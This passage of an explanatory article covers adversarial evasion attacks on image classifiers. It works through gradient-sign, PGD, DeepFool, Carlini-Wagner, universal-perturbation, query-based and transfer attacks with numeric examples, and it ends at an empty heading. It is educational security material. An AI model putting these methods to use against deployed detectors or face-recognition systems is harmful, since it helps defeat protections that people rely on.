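# Evasion Attacks and Contradictory Model Outputs on Nearly Identical Inputs

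## What an evasion attack is

In an evasion attack, an attacker slightly alters an input and gives it to a deployed machine-learning model so that the model's answer changes. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The attacker does not change the model or its training. A person comparing the original and the altered copy would treat them as the same thing, but the model gives them incompatible answers.

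In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network of that year, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They moved each number in the image up or down by 0.007, following a pattern computed from the network itself, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On GoogLeNet's pixel scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image, about one shade in 256, which the eye does not notice. The pattern alone looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence. This suggests that the attack did not work by adding a faint image of a gibbon to the panda.

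The panda is now a historical example, and it was never a very robust attack. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) reproduces the image and notes that it has only a limited ability to fool the model after geometric changes. The broader problem remains, and Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, describe it as more than a decade old and "remarkably resistant to resolution".

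### Scores, margins and distances

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Each input is a list of numbers, called components. For a photograph, these are the brightness values of the pixels. The classifier uses the components to compute a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score.

A toy classifier with two input components, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, A and B, is enough to illustrate an evasion attack. The score of class A is 3x₁ + x₂, and the score of class B is x₁ + 3x₂. For the input (0.60, 0.50), the scores are 2.3 and 2.1, so the classifier chooses A. The margin, which is the chosen class's score minus the runner-up's, is 0.2. The softmax function, the usual way to convert scores into probabilities, gives 55% confidence in A.

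The loss measures how badly the model does on an input whose right answer is known, and training consists of reducing it. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right class. If A is right, the loss here is 0.60. The gradient of a quantity is the list of rates at which it changes as each component changes. The margin's gradient is (2, −2), so raising x₁ by 0.01 adds 0.02 to the margin, and raising x₂ by 0.01 subtracts 0.02. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes from one class to the other. Here it is the line x₁ = x₂, where the two scores tie.

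Subtracting 0.06 from the first component and adding 0.06 to the second gives the input (0.54, 0.56). The scores are now 2.18 and 2.22, so the answer changes to B. The loss, still computed with A as the correct class, rises to 0.71. A change of answer between two inputs that a person would treat as the same is called a flip. The difference between the inputs, here (−0.06, 0.06), is called the perturbation and written δ.

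Two measures of a perturbation's size, called norms, are the most common in the literature. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one component, here 0.06. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, here about 0.085. The budget, written ε, is the largest size that an attack or a test allows. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04, no perturbation can flip the toy classifier at this input, because it can reduce the margin of 0.2 by at most 2 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.16. With a budget of 0.06, the maximum reduction is 0.24, which is enough to flip the classifier.

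On larger inputs, a change can be small in one norm and large in the other. In an image with 10,000 components, changing every component by 0.007 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.007 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.7. Changing a single component by 0.7 gives the same ℓ2 norm but an ℓ∞ norm a hundred times larger, and it creates a dot that anyone might notice.

A budget also means little without the scale of the input and a reason for choosing that budget. Goodfellow and colleagues justified very small budgets by arguing that a sensor or file format would discard the difference anyway, so a classifier has no reason to respond to it. They nevertheless allowed 0.25 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, on the grounds that each pixel there amounts to ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. Johnson and Rim instead measure the perturbation relative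 to the size of the input, and they point out that the budgets now conventional in research go well beyond what is imperceptible. A perturbation within the budget may therefore still be visible, so any claim that it is invisible needs to be checked by eye.

### The formal definition and its variants

Write f for the classifier and x for the original input. An adversarial example is then an input x + δ for which

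f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of δ in the chosen norm. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, still start from this form. It covers untargeted attacks, in which any other answer will do. In a targeted attack the attacker also chooses the new class. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in that second way in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013): they fixed a target class and asked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make the network choose it, with all pixel values staying in their legal range. One formulation asks whether a flip exists within a given distance, the other how far away the nearest one lies.

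When a model outputs a quantity instead of a class, the definition of an evasion attack needs a threshold for how much the output must change. Johnson and Rim study a network that predicts tsunami heights from geodetic measurements, and they count a 0.5% change in the measurements as adversarial if it changes the predicted surface elevation by 30%.

The formula above does not include the correct answer. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three definitions of success in the literature. Let x′ be the altered input and c(x) the true label of x.

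- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The model's answer differs from its own earlier answer.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The model is wrong about the altered input, judged by that input's own true label.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The model fails to recover the true label of the original.

The three definitions coincide when the model classified the original correctly, so f(x) = c(x), and the alteration did not change the true label, so c(x) = c(x′). The right-hand sides are then all the same label. The panda example meets both conditions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that accurate classifiers and small perturbations nearly always meet them, which is why much of the literature can ignore the difference. When either condition fails, the definitions differ.

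| True labels, x → x′ | Model's answers, x → x′ | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| panda → panda | panda → gibbon | yes | yes | yes |
| panda → panda | gibbon → panda | yes | no | no |
| panda → panda | gibbon → gibbon | no | yes | yes |
| panda → gibbon | panda → gibbon | yes | no | yes |
| panda → gibbon | panda → panda | no | yes | no |

In the second row, the model was wrong about the original input and right about the altered one. The prediction changed, but neither of the other definitions counts this as a successful attack, because the alteration corrected an error. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, use a stricter definition that requires a correct answer on the original, which also excludes the pair. They then ask whether the original should be treated as the adversarial point, seen from its neighbour. If the two inputs swap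 roles, the pair matches the first row of the table and satisfies every definition. Whether two contradictory outputs count as a successful attack can therefore depend on which input came first and which answer was right.

The last two rows apply only when the alteration changes what the thing really is. This rarely happens with a budget of one shade in 256, but it can with larger budgets. Some altered images also leave people unsure. Diochnos and colleagues mention pictures confusing enough that a person with little time might reasonably answer "I do not know".

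An example from Diochnos and colleagues shows how much the definitions can differ. The inputs are rows of on/off switches in random positions. Suppose the true rule answers "yes" when four particular switches are on, while the model has learned to require twenty. By their formulas, an adversary must flip about ten switches, on average, to change the model's prediction, but at most five to reach an input that the model gets wrong. The same model therefore looks at least twice as robust under the first definition as under the second. If the model has learned the true rule exactly, no number of flipped switches will produce an error, although flipping switches can still correctly change its prediction.

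Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for this reason, but applying it requires knowing the true label of every altered input. The prediction-change definition requires only the two outputs, which makes it the natural definition of a flip but a poor measure of harm by itself.

### When the attacker acts, and what the attacker knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification published by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks partly by the stage at which they happen. Evasion happens at deployment, when the model is finished and the attacker controls only its inputs. Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker inserts or modifies training examples or interferes with the model's parameters. A backdoor attack requires control at both stages. The attacker first uses poisoned examples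 to train the model to respond to a trigger pattern, then later adds that pattern to an input to cause a wrong answer. Vassilev and colleagues add that an attacker can also plant a backdoor through the source code, particularly where the model's owner has outsourced the training.

A backdoor and an evasion attack can look identical to someone who sees only the model's inputs and outputs, since in both cases a small pattern on an input changes the answer. But someone planted the backdoor in the model, whereas an evasion attack exploits a sensitivity that ordinary training left behind.

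NIST's classification also separates attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. Few real attackers know this much, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that white-box attacks are studied mainly to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but can send it queries and read the replies. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters.

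In the toy classifier, a white-box attacker can read the gradient (2, −2) from the formulas. A black-box attacker who sees the scores can recover it by raising each input component slightly and measuring the change in the margin. One who sees only the final label learns nothing from these small changes until one crosses the decision boundary, and so needs a slower search. A black-box attacker can also prepare the example on a different model and rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example to work on models other than the one it was made for.

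### Origins

The first clear cases came from email. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and around the same time Lowd and Meek, showed that adversarial examples existed for the linear classifiers in spam filters. A spammer could defeat these classifiers by adding innocent words to a message. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea back further, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. In 2013 two groups independently found that they could construct adversarial examples effectively by following gradients. Biggio and colleagues applied this method to classifiers that separate malicious from benign inputs, including small neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues applied it to deep networks for image recognition and coined the term "adversarial example". Diochnos and colleagues suggest that the subject gained momentum because readers could see no difference between two images that the network had labeled differently.

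### The weakness and the attack

Spam filters faced real opponents from the start, but the panda example came from researchers who were examining their own kind of system and exposed a weakness in it. Descriptions of the subject often don't separate attacks from weaknesses. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, first describes an adversarial example as the result of a well-crafted perturbation made to produce a wrong output, which implies a person with a purpose. It then restates this mathematically as the existence of such inputs at a very small distance from the original, which doesn't require anyone to be trying to cause an error.

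The mathematics describes only the weakness. In the toy classifier, the input (0.54, 0.56) belongs to class B whether or not anybody looks for it. Diochnos and colleagues make the same point about their three definitions, which state only that a nearby input with the required property exists, even if finding it would be computationally infeasible. For an attack, somebody also has to find such an input, or come across a method that produces one, and give it to the model in order to change the answer.

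A flipped output does not by itself show that someone attacked the model. If an input lies close to the model's decision boundary, a camera or a file conversion can accidentally push it across and flip the output. Contradictory outputs also have causes that don't involve an altered input. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude non-adversarial failures, such as plain inaccuracy, from their classification.

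A real attack also does not have to resemble the panda. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without computing any gradients. NIST's category also includes the more than 80,000 attempts to fool the ID.me face-recognition service in the second half of 2020, some of them by people wearing masks or presenting pictures of somebody else. Those attempts were deliberate, but a mask is not a small perturbation under any usual budget, and a person looking at the two faces would not call them the same input. The size and texture of a change are therefore weak evidence for or against intent. Better evidence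 is who made the altered copy, how they made it, and what they stood to gain from the new answer.

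## How an attacker finds a small change that flips the answer

An attacker cannot try every possible change. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 components, and even if each could only go up, go down or stay the same, the number of altered copies would have 1,466 digits. The attacker therefore needs a rule for choosing which way to move each component. Linear classifiers have an exact rule, and the main attacks on neural networks apply it to models that are only roughly linear.

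### Many small changes to a linear score

A linear classifier with two classes can use a single score, w·x + b, where x is the input, w is a list of weights, one per component of x, and b is a constant. The product w·x is found by multiplying each component by its weight and adding the results. The classifier outputs A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, whatever the input is.

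Suppose the attacker wants to lower the score and may change each component by at most ε. Components with positive weights should go down by ε, and components with negative weights should go up by ε. Each one then lowers the score by ε times the absolute value of its weight, which is the most it can contribute. The total shift is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

and no other perturbation within the budget shifts the score further. Goodfellow and colleagues write this as εmn, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of components. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however many components there are, but the shift grows in proportion to n.

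Suppose an input has 3,072 components with values between 0 and 1, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the unaltered input has a score of 0.5. The attacker can change each component by up to 8/255, or eight shades on the usual 256-shade scale. The absolute weights add up to 30.72, so the worst perturbation shifts the score by 30.72 × 8/255, or about 0.96. This lowers the score to −0.46 and flips the answer, although no single component contributes more than about 0.0003. A change of about 0.0163 per component (0.5 / 30.72), or a little over four shades, would be enough to flip it.

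Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each component goes up or down by eight shades. The perturbation has the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sizes as before, but most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is zero, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is 0.01 × 8/255 × √3072, or about 0.017, so the score stays close to 0.5. The shift grows in proportion to n when the changes are aligned, but its typical size grows only in proportion to √n when they are random. The aligned perturbation is therefore √3072, or about 55, times as effective. To flip this input, a random pattern would have to produce a shift almost 29 standard deviations from the average, which has a probability below 1 in 10¹⁷⁹.

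Testing a model with random noise can therefore greatly understate the danger. In this example, an attacker can flip the classifier's answer with a change of five shades, but random noise would have to reach about 230 shades to produce a typical shift of 0.5, if we ignore the limits of the pixel range. A tester who relied on noise might conclude that the classifier tolerates almost any disturbance.

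Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the linear case on a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered by the exact rule with a budget of 0.25. They also tried to prepare a neural network for attacks by randomly adding or subtracting the budget at every pixel during training. The network still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Random noise rarely comes close to the worst direction, so training on it includes few examples that resemble an attack.

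### Replacing the weights with a gradient

A neural network passes the input through several layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear function after each, so the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the others. But for small enough changes to a particular input, the entries of the gradient act as weights. The attacker only needs these weights to hold approximately between one image and its altered copy.

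Many networks are piecewise linear, which means that the input space divides into regions where the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the borders of these regions along straight lines through the input space. Ordinary inputs and their adversarial copies lay in different regions, and the line from an input towards its adversarial copy crossed more borders than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this refutes the basic assumption of the theory that adversarial examples result from linearity.

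*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) used the first 1,000 test images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It tracked the score of the attacker's chosen class along the straight line from each original image to its adversarial example. The score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. This finding and the 2019 result can both hold, since a line can cross many regions and still produce a nearly straight graph if the slope changes little at each border. The 2016 test may also be biased towards near-linear results, because it covered only examples that a gradient-based search had already found. The 2019 result is a problem for exact linearity as an explanation of adversarial examples, but it matters little to an attacker using the gradient to find them, because approximate linearity is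 enough.

Putting the gradient in place of the weights gives the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

L(x, y) is the loss when the correct label is y, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. The plus sign is there because the attacker wants to increase the loss. With a budget of 0.06, the formula gives the perturbation that flipped the toy classifier earlier. The same formula also produced the altered panda.

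The method takes little computation because backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all 3,072 rates in one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to make the adversarial digits in their noise experiment, where the network trained without noise had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

But the single-step method relies entirely on the gradient at the original input, so if the slope changes along the way, some components move in the wrong direction. Carlini and Wagner measured how much this matters by attacking Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack had to produce a specific wrong class, chosen at random. The single-step method succeeded on 2% of images, while a version that took many small steps succeeded on 99%. Both methods could make the change as large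 as they needed, so the single-step method failed because it changed the image in the wrong direction.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard multi-step attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))),

where xᵗ is the altered input after t steps, α is the step size and Π stands for the projection, which returns the input to the budget whenever a step has taken it outside. The name refers to descent because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. The attack proceeds as follows.

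1. Choose a random starting point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every component by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means setting any component that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit. For an ℓ2 budget, it means shrinking the whole perturbation until its length is ε. Pixel values must also stay in their legal range.
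5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from another random point, and keep the most damaging result of all the runs.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 shades and a step of 2, so a pixel with an original value of 120 can take any value from 112 to 128. Suppose its random starting offset is zero and raising its value increases the loss for the first five steps. The first four steps take it to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The fifth takes it to 130, and the projection pulls it back to 128. It stays there unless changes to other pixels reverse the sign of its gradient, in which case the next step lowers it to 126. The fast gradient sign method would have moved the pixel to 128 in a single step and stopped.

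The number of steps matters too. A pixel that starts at 113 and has to reach 128 only gets to 127 after seven steps of 2. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps to train a CIFAR-10 network against the attack and up to 20 to test it. The trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. The network and the budget were the same in all three tests, so the single-step test alone would have made the network look about ten percentage points more robust than the 20-step test showed.

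Restarts are useful because a run can stop at a local maximum, a point where no small change raises the loss even though a higher loss exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, typically almost perpendicular to each other, but the final losses for each image were very similar, with no extreme outliers. On a digit classifier they had trained to resist attack, going from one run of 100 steps to 20 runs lowered accuracy only from 91.8% to 89.3%.

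From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find a much higher loss than PGD does. They did not prove it, and they acknowledged that isolated points with a higher loss might exist. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) compared PGD with a known optimum by building networks simple enough that they could calculate the best perturbation. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two perturbations in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. PGD's perturbations scored between 0.92 and 0.97 against the calculated optimum, while random ones scored about 0. These networks were linear up to the final choice of class, so this was an easy test for a gradient method. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark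 attack for evaluating defences.

### Searching for the smallest sufficient change

PGD looks for a flip within a budget that the attacker has set in advance. Other attacks look for the nearest flip, however far away it is. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start again from the linear case. The shortest way to a flat decision boundary is perpendicular to it, so for a score f(x) = w·x + b the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is

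r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 length of the weight list. In the example with 3,072 components, this perturbation has a length of 0.90 and changes each component by 0.0163, the same four shades as before.

For a network, DeepFool replaces the score with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to where that approximation is zero, and repeats until the label changes. If there are several classes, it estimates the distance to each class's boundary and moves towards the closest. Finally, it enlarges the perturbation by 2% to push the input across the boundary. In the toy classifier, the margin of 0.2 and the gradient (2, −2) give a perturbation of (−0.05, 0.05), which moves the input to (0.55, 0.55), where the classes tie. Enlarging the perturbation to (−0.051, 0.051) changes the answer to B.

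On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations had an average length of 0.19% of the image's length, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method, but each took 0.8 seconds to find instead of 0.08. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fast gradient sign method, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave it one perturbation size for all images, large enough to flip 90% of them, while DeepFool stopped as soon as each image flipped. They also noted that DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

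Carlini and Wagner's attack often finds a smaller one. It searches for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ).

The first term measures the size of the change. In the second term, f now stands for a penalty rather than the classifier's score. The penalty is the amount by which the highest-scoring other class leads the attacker's chosen class, and it is zero when the chosen class is tied or ahead. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If c is too small, the search keeps the change too small to cross the boundary, and if c is too large, the search crosses it with a larger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a binary search to find the smallest c that works.

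For the toy classifier with c = 0.02, the best compromise is a perturbation of length 0.028, which reduces A's lead from 0.2 to 0.12 but does not change the answer. At c = 0.05, the perturbation has length 0.071 and reaches the boundary. Increasing c further brings no benefit.

Two details make the attack reliable on real networks. First, the penalty uses the class scores rather than the probabilities computed from them. When a network is extremely confident, the probabilities barely respond to small changes in the input, and a computer may round their gradient to zero. Carlini and Wagner found that a defence called defensive distillation had stopped earlier attacks this way, even though adversarial examples still existed. Their own attack succeeded on every image they tried. Second, the attack corrects for rounding. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so saving the altered image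 can erase part of a very small perturbation. Carlini and Wagner rounded the pixels before counting a success and, if rounding had undone the flip, adjusted pixels one at a time until it returned.

The search is slow compared with a single gradient step. When comparing versions of the penalty, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image, running 10,000 steps for each value. But none of their attacks took more than a few minutes per image, so the time needed would not deter an attacker. On ImageNet, the smallest untargeted perturbations they found had an average ℓ2 length of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. Such figures are only upper limits on the distance to the nearest input that flips the answer, because a better search may find a closer one.

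### Choosing the new answer

All of these methods have targeted versions. In a gradient attack, the attacker replaces the correct label in the loss with the desired one and subtracts the gradient instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for the desired class. Carlini and Wagner's penalty already contains a target. Carlini and Wagner point out that an untargeted attack is in effect a shortcut for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result.

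Their results for Inception v3 show how much the extra control increases the size of the change, measured on a scale where each component runs from 0 to 1.

| Attacker's goal | Average ℓ2 size | Average ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 0.32 | 0.004 |
| A randomly chosen class | 0.96 | 0.006 |
| The hardest class to reach | 2.22 | 0.01 |

In ℓ2 length, the hardest class to target requires a perturbation seven times as large as an untargeted attack does. But the images have 268,203 components, so a perturbation of length 2.22 spread evenly over them changes each by only about one shade. In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested targeted attacks on several architectures, using copies of the same images at different resolutions. They describe targeted attacks as modestly harder than untargeted ones and found that the difference shrank as resolution increased.

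### One perturbation for many inputs

The attacks described so far compute a new change for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that flips the model's answer on most inputs when added to them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns by going through a set of sample images one by one. For each image that the current pattern didn't already flip, they used DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would flip it, added that change to the pattern, and projected the pattern back into the budget. They went through the set repeatedly until the pattern flipped a large enough share of the images.

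Patterns made from 10,000 sample images with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 shades changed the answers of six well-known networks on between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 new images. The pattern made for GoogLeNet from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still flipped the answer on more than 30% of new images. A later survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), reports a rate of about 50% with 2,000 sample images.

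These percentages use the prediction-change definition, so they count changed answers, not errors. The budget is also about ten times that of the panda example, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the result "quasi-imperceptible", which is a weaker claim than invisible.

The same experiments compared the universal pattern with random noise on a real network. At an ℓ2 length of 2,000, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the universal pattern flipped 85% of images, while random patterns flipped only 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that a random perturbation would need a length of about 20,000 to flip most images. They multiplied the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation by the square root of the number of components, the same factor that gave 55 in the linear example.

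With a universal pattern, the attacker does nearly all the work beforehand. The attacker needs the gradients of some model to build the pattern, but can then add it to an image without calculating anything for that particular image. This would suit an attacker who cannot know the input in advance, such as someone interfering with a live camera feed.

### Searching with queries alone

A black-box attacker cannot run backpropagation on the target model, because that requires its parameters. If the model returns scores, the attacker can still recover the gradient by raising one component at a time, as with the toy classifier. An input with 3,072 components takes 3,073 queries per gradient, including one for the original input. A 20-step PGD attack that estimated a new gradient at every step would take 61,460 queries for one image, while a white-box attacker needs 20 backward passes.

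A partial estimate of the gradient is often enough. The attacker can take a small step in a random direction, which changes all the components at once, and measure how much the score changes. The attacker repeats this for several perpendicular directions, weights each direction by the change it caused, and adds them up to get an approximate gradient. Its cosine similarity with the true gradient is typically √(q/n), where q is the number of directions and n is the number of components. A step of fixed ℓ2 length in the estimated direction achieves this same fraction of the largest effect possible for a step of that length. With a single random direction and 3072 components, the fraction is 1/√3072, or 0.018, which is the factor of 55 again.

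If the model returns only a label, the attacker begins with an input that already receives the wrong answer, such as an ordinary picture of another class. A binary search along the straight line between this picture and the original finds a point on the decision boundary, where the answer changes. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of the distance. Even a tiny step from the boundary can change the label, so the attacker tries small steps in random directions and records which lead to the wrong answer and which lead back to the right one. Adding up the directions that lead to the wrong answer and subtracting the others gives an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attacker takes a step that way, searches back towards the original image for a closer crossing point, and repeats.

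A label gives only the sign of each change, not its amount. Even so, if the boundary is nearly flat around the crossing point, the expected similarity for an estimate from labels is about 0.8 times that for an estimate from scores. The calculated values for 3,072 components are as follows.

| Directions tested | Similarity using scores | Similarity using labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
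| 100 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 3,072 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Testing each direction takes one query, and the starting score or the search for the boundary adds a few more. Twenty rounds with 1,000 directions each would take about 20,000 queries, whether the attacker sees scores or labels. Attackers can need fewer queries if they change blocks of neighbouring pixels together. Blocks of four by four pixels leave 192 values to estimate instead of 3,072, but the search then misses any pattern finer than a block.

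Rounded scores make the search harder. In the linear example, moving one component by the full eight shades changes the score by about 0.0003, which disappears if the service reports two decimal places. The attacker would have to change many components at once to see an effect. A service can also limit the number of queries or block an account that sends thousands of almost identical images, so attackers have reason to do most of the search elsewhere.

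### Transfer from a substitute model

The alternative is to attack a different model and rely on the adversarial examples transferring to the target. The attacker obtains or trains a substitute for the target, computes adversarial examples using the substitute's gradients, and sends only the finished examples to the target. If no suitable substitute is available, the attacker can send the target a set of inputs, record its answers and train a new model to reproduce them. After that, each attack may take only one query to the target. Carlini and Wagner cite earlier work that used this method successfully to justify assuming a white-box attacker in their own tests.

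Success depends heavily on the substitute. Mądry and colleagues attacked their robustly trained CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD examples from three sources. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% on unaltered images to 50.0% on examples computed from the network itself, and to 64.2% on examples from a copy trained separately by the same method. It fell only to 86.0% on examples from a copy that had the same architecture and training data but was trained in the ordinary way.

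Transfer can also work better in one direction than in the other. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on an ordinary digit classifier and on an adversarially trained one, then tested each set on the other model. Examples made on the ordinary model caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained model, while those made on the adversarially trained model caused a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one.

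Universal perturbations also transfer to some extent. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a pattern computed on VGG-19, an image-recognition network, changed the answers of the five other networks tested on 53.6% to 73.5% of images. A pattern computed on GoogLeNet did so on only 39.2% to 46.2%. An attacker with either pattern could flip a large share of an unfamiliar network's answers without querying it first.

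In their 2026 experiments, Stevinson and colleagues directly varied the similarity between small artificial networks. The share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the networks came to arrange their learned features in the same way. These networks were built for the experiments, so the range does not predict the rate for any particular pair of commercial systems.

An adversarial example is more likely to transfer if the attacker pushes it past the boundary. The setting κ in Carlini and Wagner's penalty makes the search continue until the chosen class leads by a given amount. The resulting perturbation is larger, but the example may still work if the target's boundary is in a slightly different place. Carlini and Wagner used such high-confidence examples to carry attacks from an unprotected network to one protected by defensive distillation. If an example still fails to transfer,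 the attacker can enlarge the perturbation until the target's answer changes, then use queries to the target to move the example back towards the original input.

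## What models learn that makes small changes effective

An attacker can use the gradient to make thousands of tiny changes add up, but the gradient does not explain why training puts weight on patterns that people do not notice, or why separately trained networks often have the same weak spots. Two possible explanations concern what the model has learned. One is that the training data contain faint patterns that do predict the label, and the model uses them. The other is that the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so changing one concept disturbs others.

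### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed the first account. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

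E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E stands for the average over the data. The feature is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0,

where the minimum runs over all allowed perturbations δ. A useful feature that fails this second test is a non-robust feature.

An average of many faint signals can be a feature of this kind. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 components, measured from mid-grey, equals 0.01 · y plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single component gives the right class only 54% of the time. Averaging all of them reduces the noise to 0.0018, which puts the signal 5.5 standard deviations from zero, so the average almost always gives the right class. After scaling, its usefulness is 0.98. An attacker who moves every component by 0.02, or about five shades,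 can change the average signal from 0.01 · y to −0.01 · y, which lowers the usefulness to −0.98. By contrast, if the brightness of a large patch averages +0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other, the same attack can only shrink those averages to +0.48 and −0.48.

Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not that feature holds up under attack. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples exploit patterns that generalise well, and that the model's answers look absurd only because people judge similarity by other features.

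Ilyas and colleagues first tested this by removing non-robust features from the training images. They started with a network that had been trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the network's last internal layer produced almost the same output as it did for the original. The adjusted image kept the features that the robust network used, while any other patterns came from the unrelated image and carried no information about the label. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was accurate on normal test images and also fairly robust. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

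### Training on wrong labels

Their second experiment kept the non-robust features and made everything else misleading. It had five steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to another one, such as every dog to "cat".
3. Make a small targeted perturbation so that the classifier gives the target class.
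4. Store the altered image with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network on the altered images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

The labels in the new training set look wrong to a person. For example, an image of a dog with an invisible perturbation is labeled "cat". Networks trained on this set still classified many ordinary test images correctly, on both CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet.

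| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the lowest accuracy but the most convincing result. A network that learned from the visible content would learn to label dogs as cats and would get nearly every test dog wrong. To reach 43.7% on unaltered images, the network must have learned from the perturbations, so the perturbation towards "cat" must have contained something that real pictures of cats also contain.

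### Objections to the experiment

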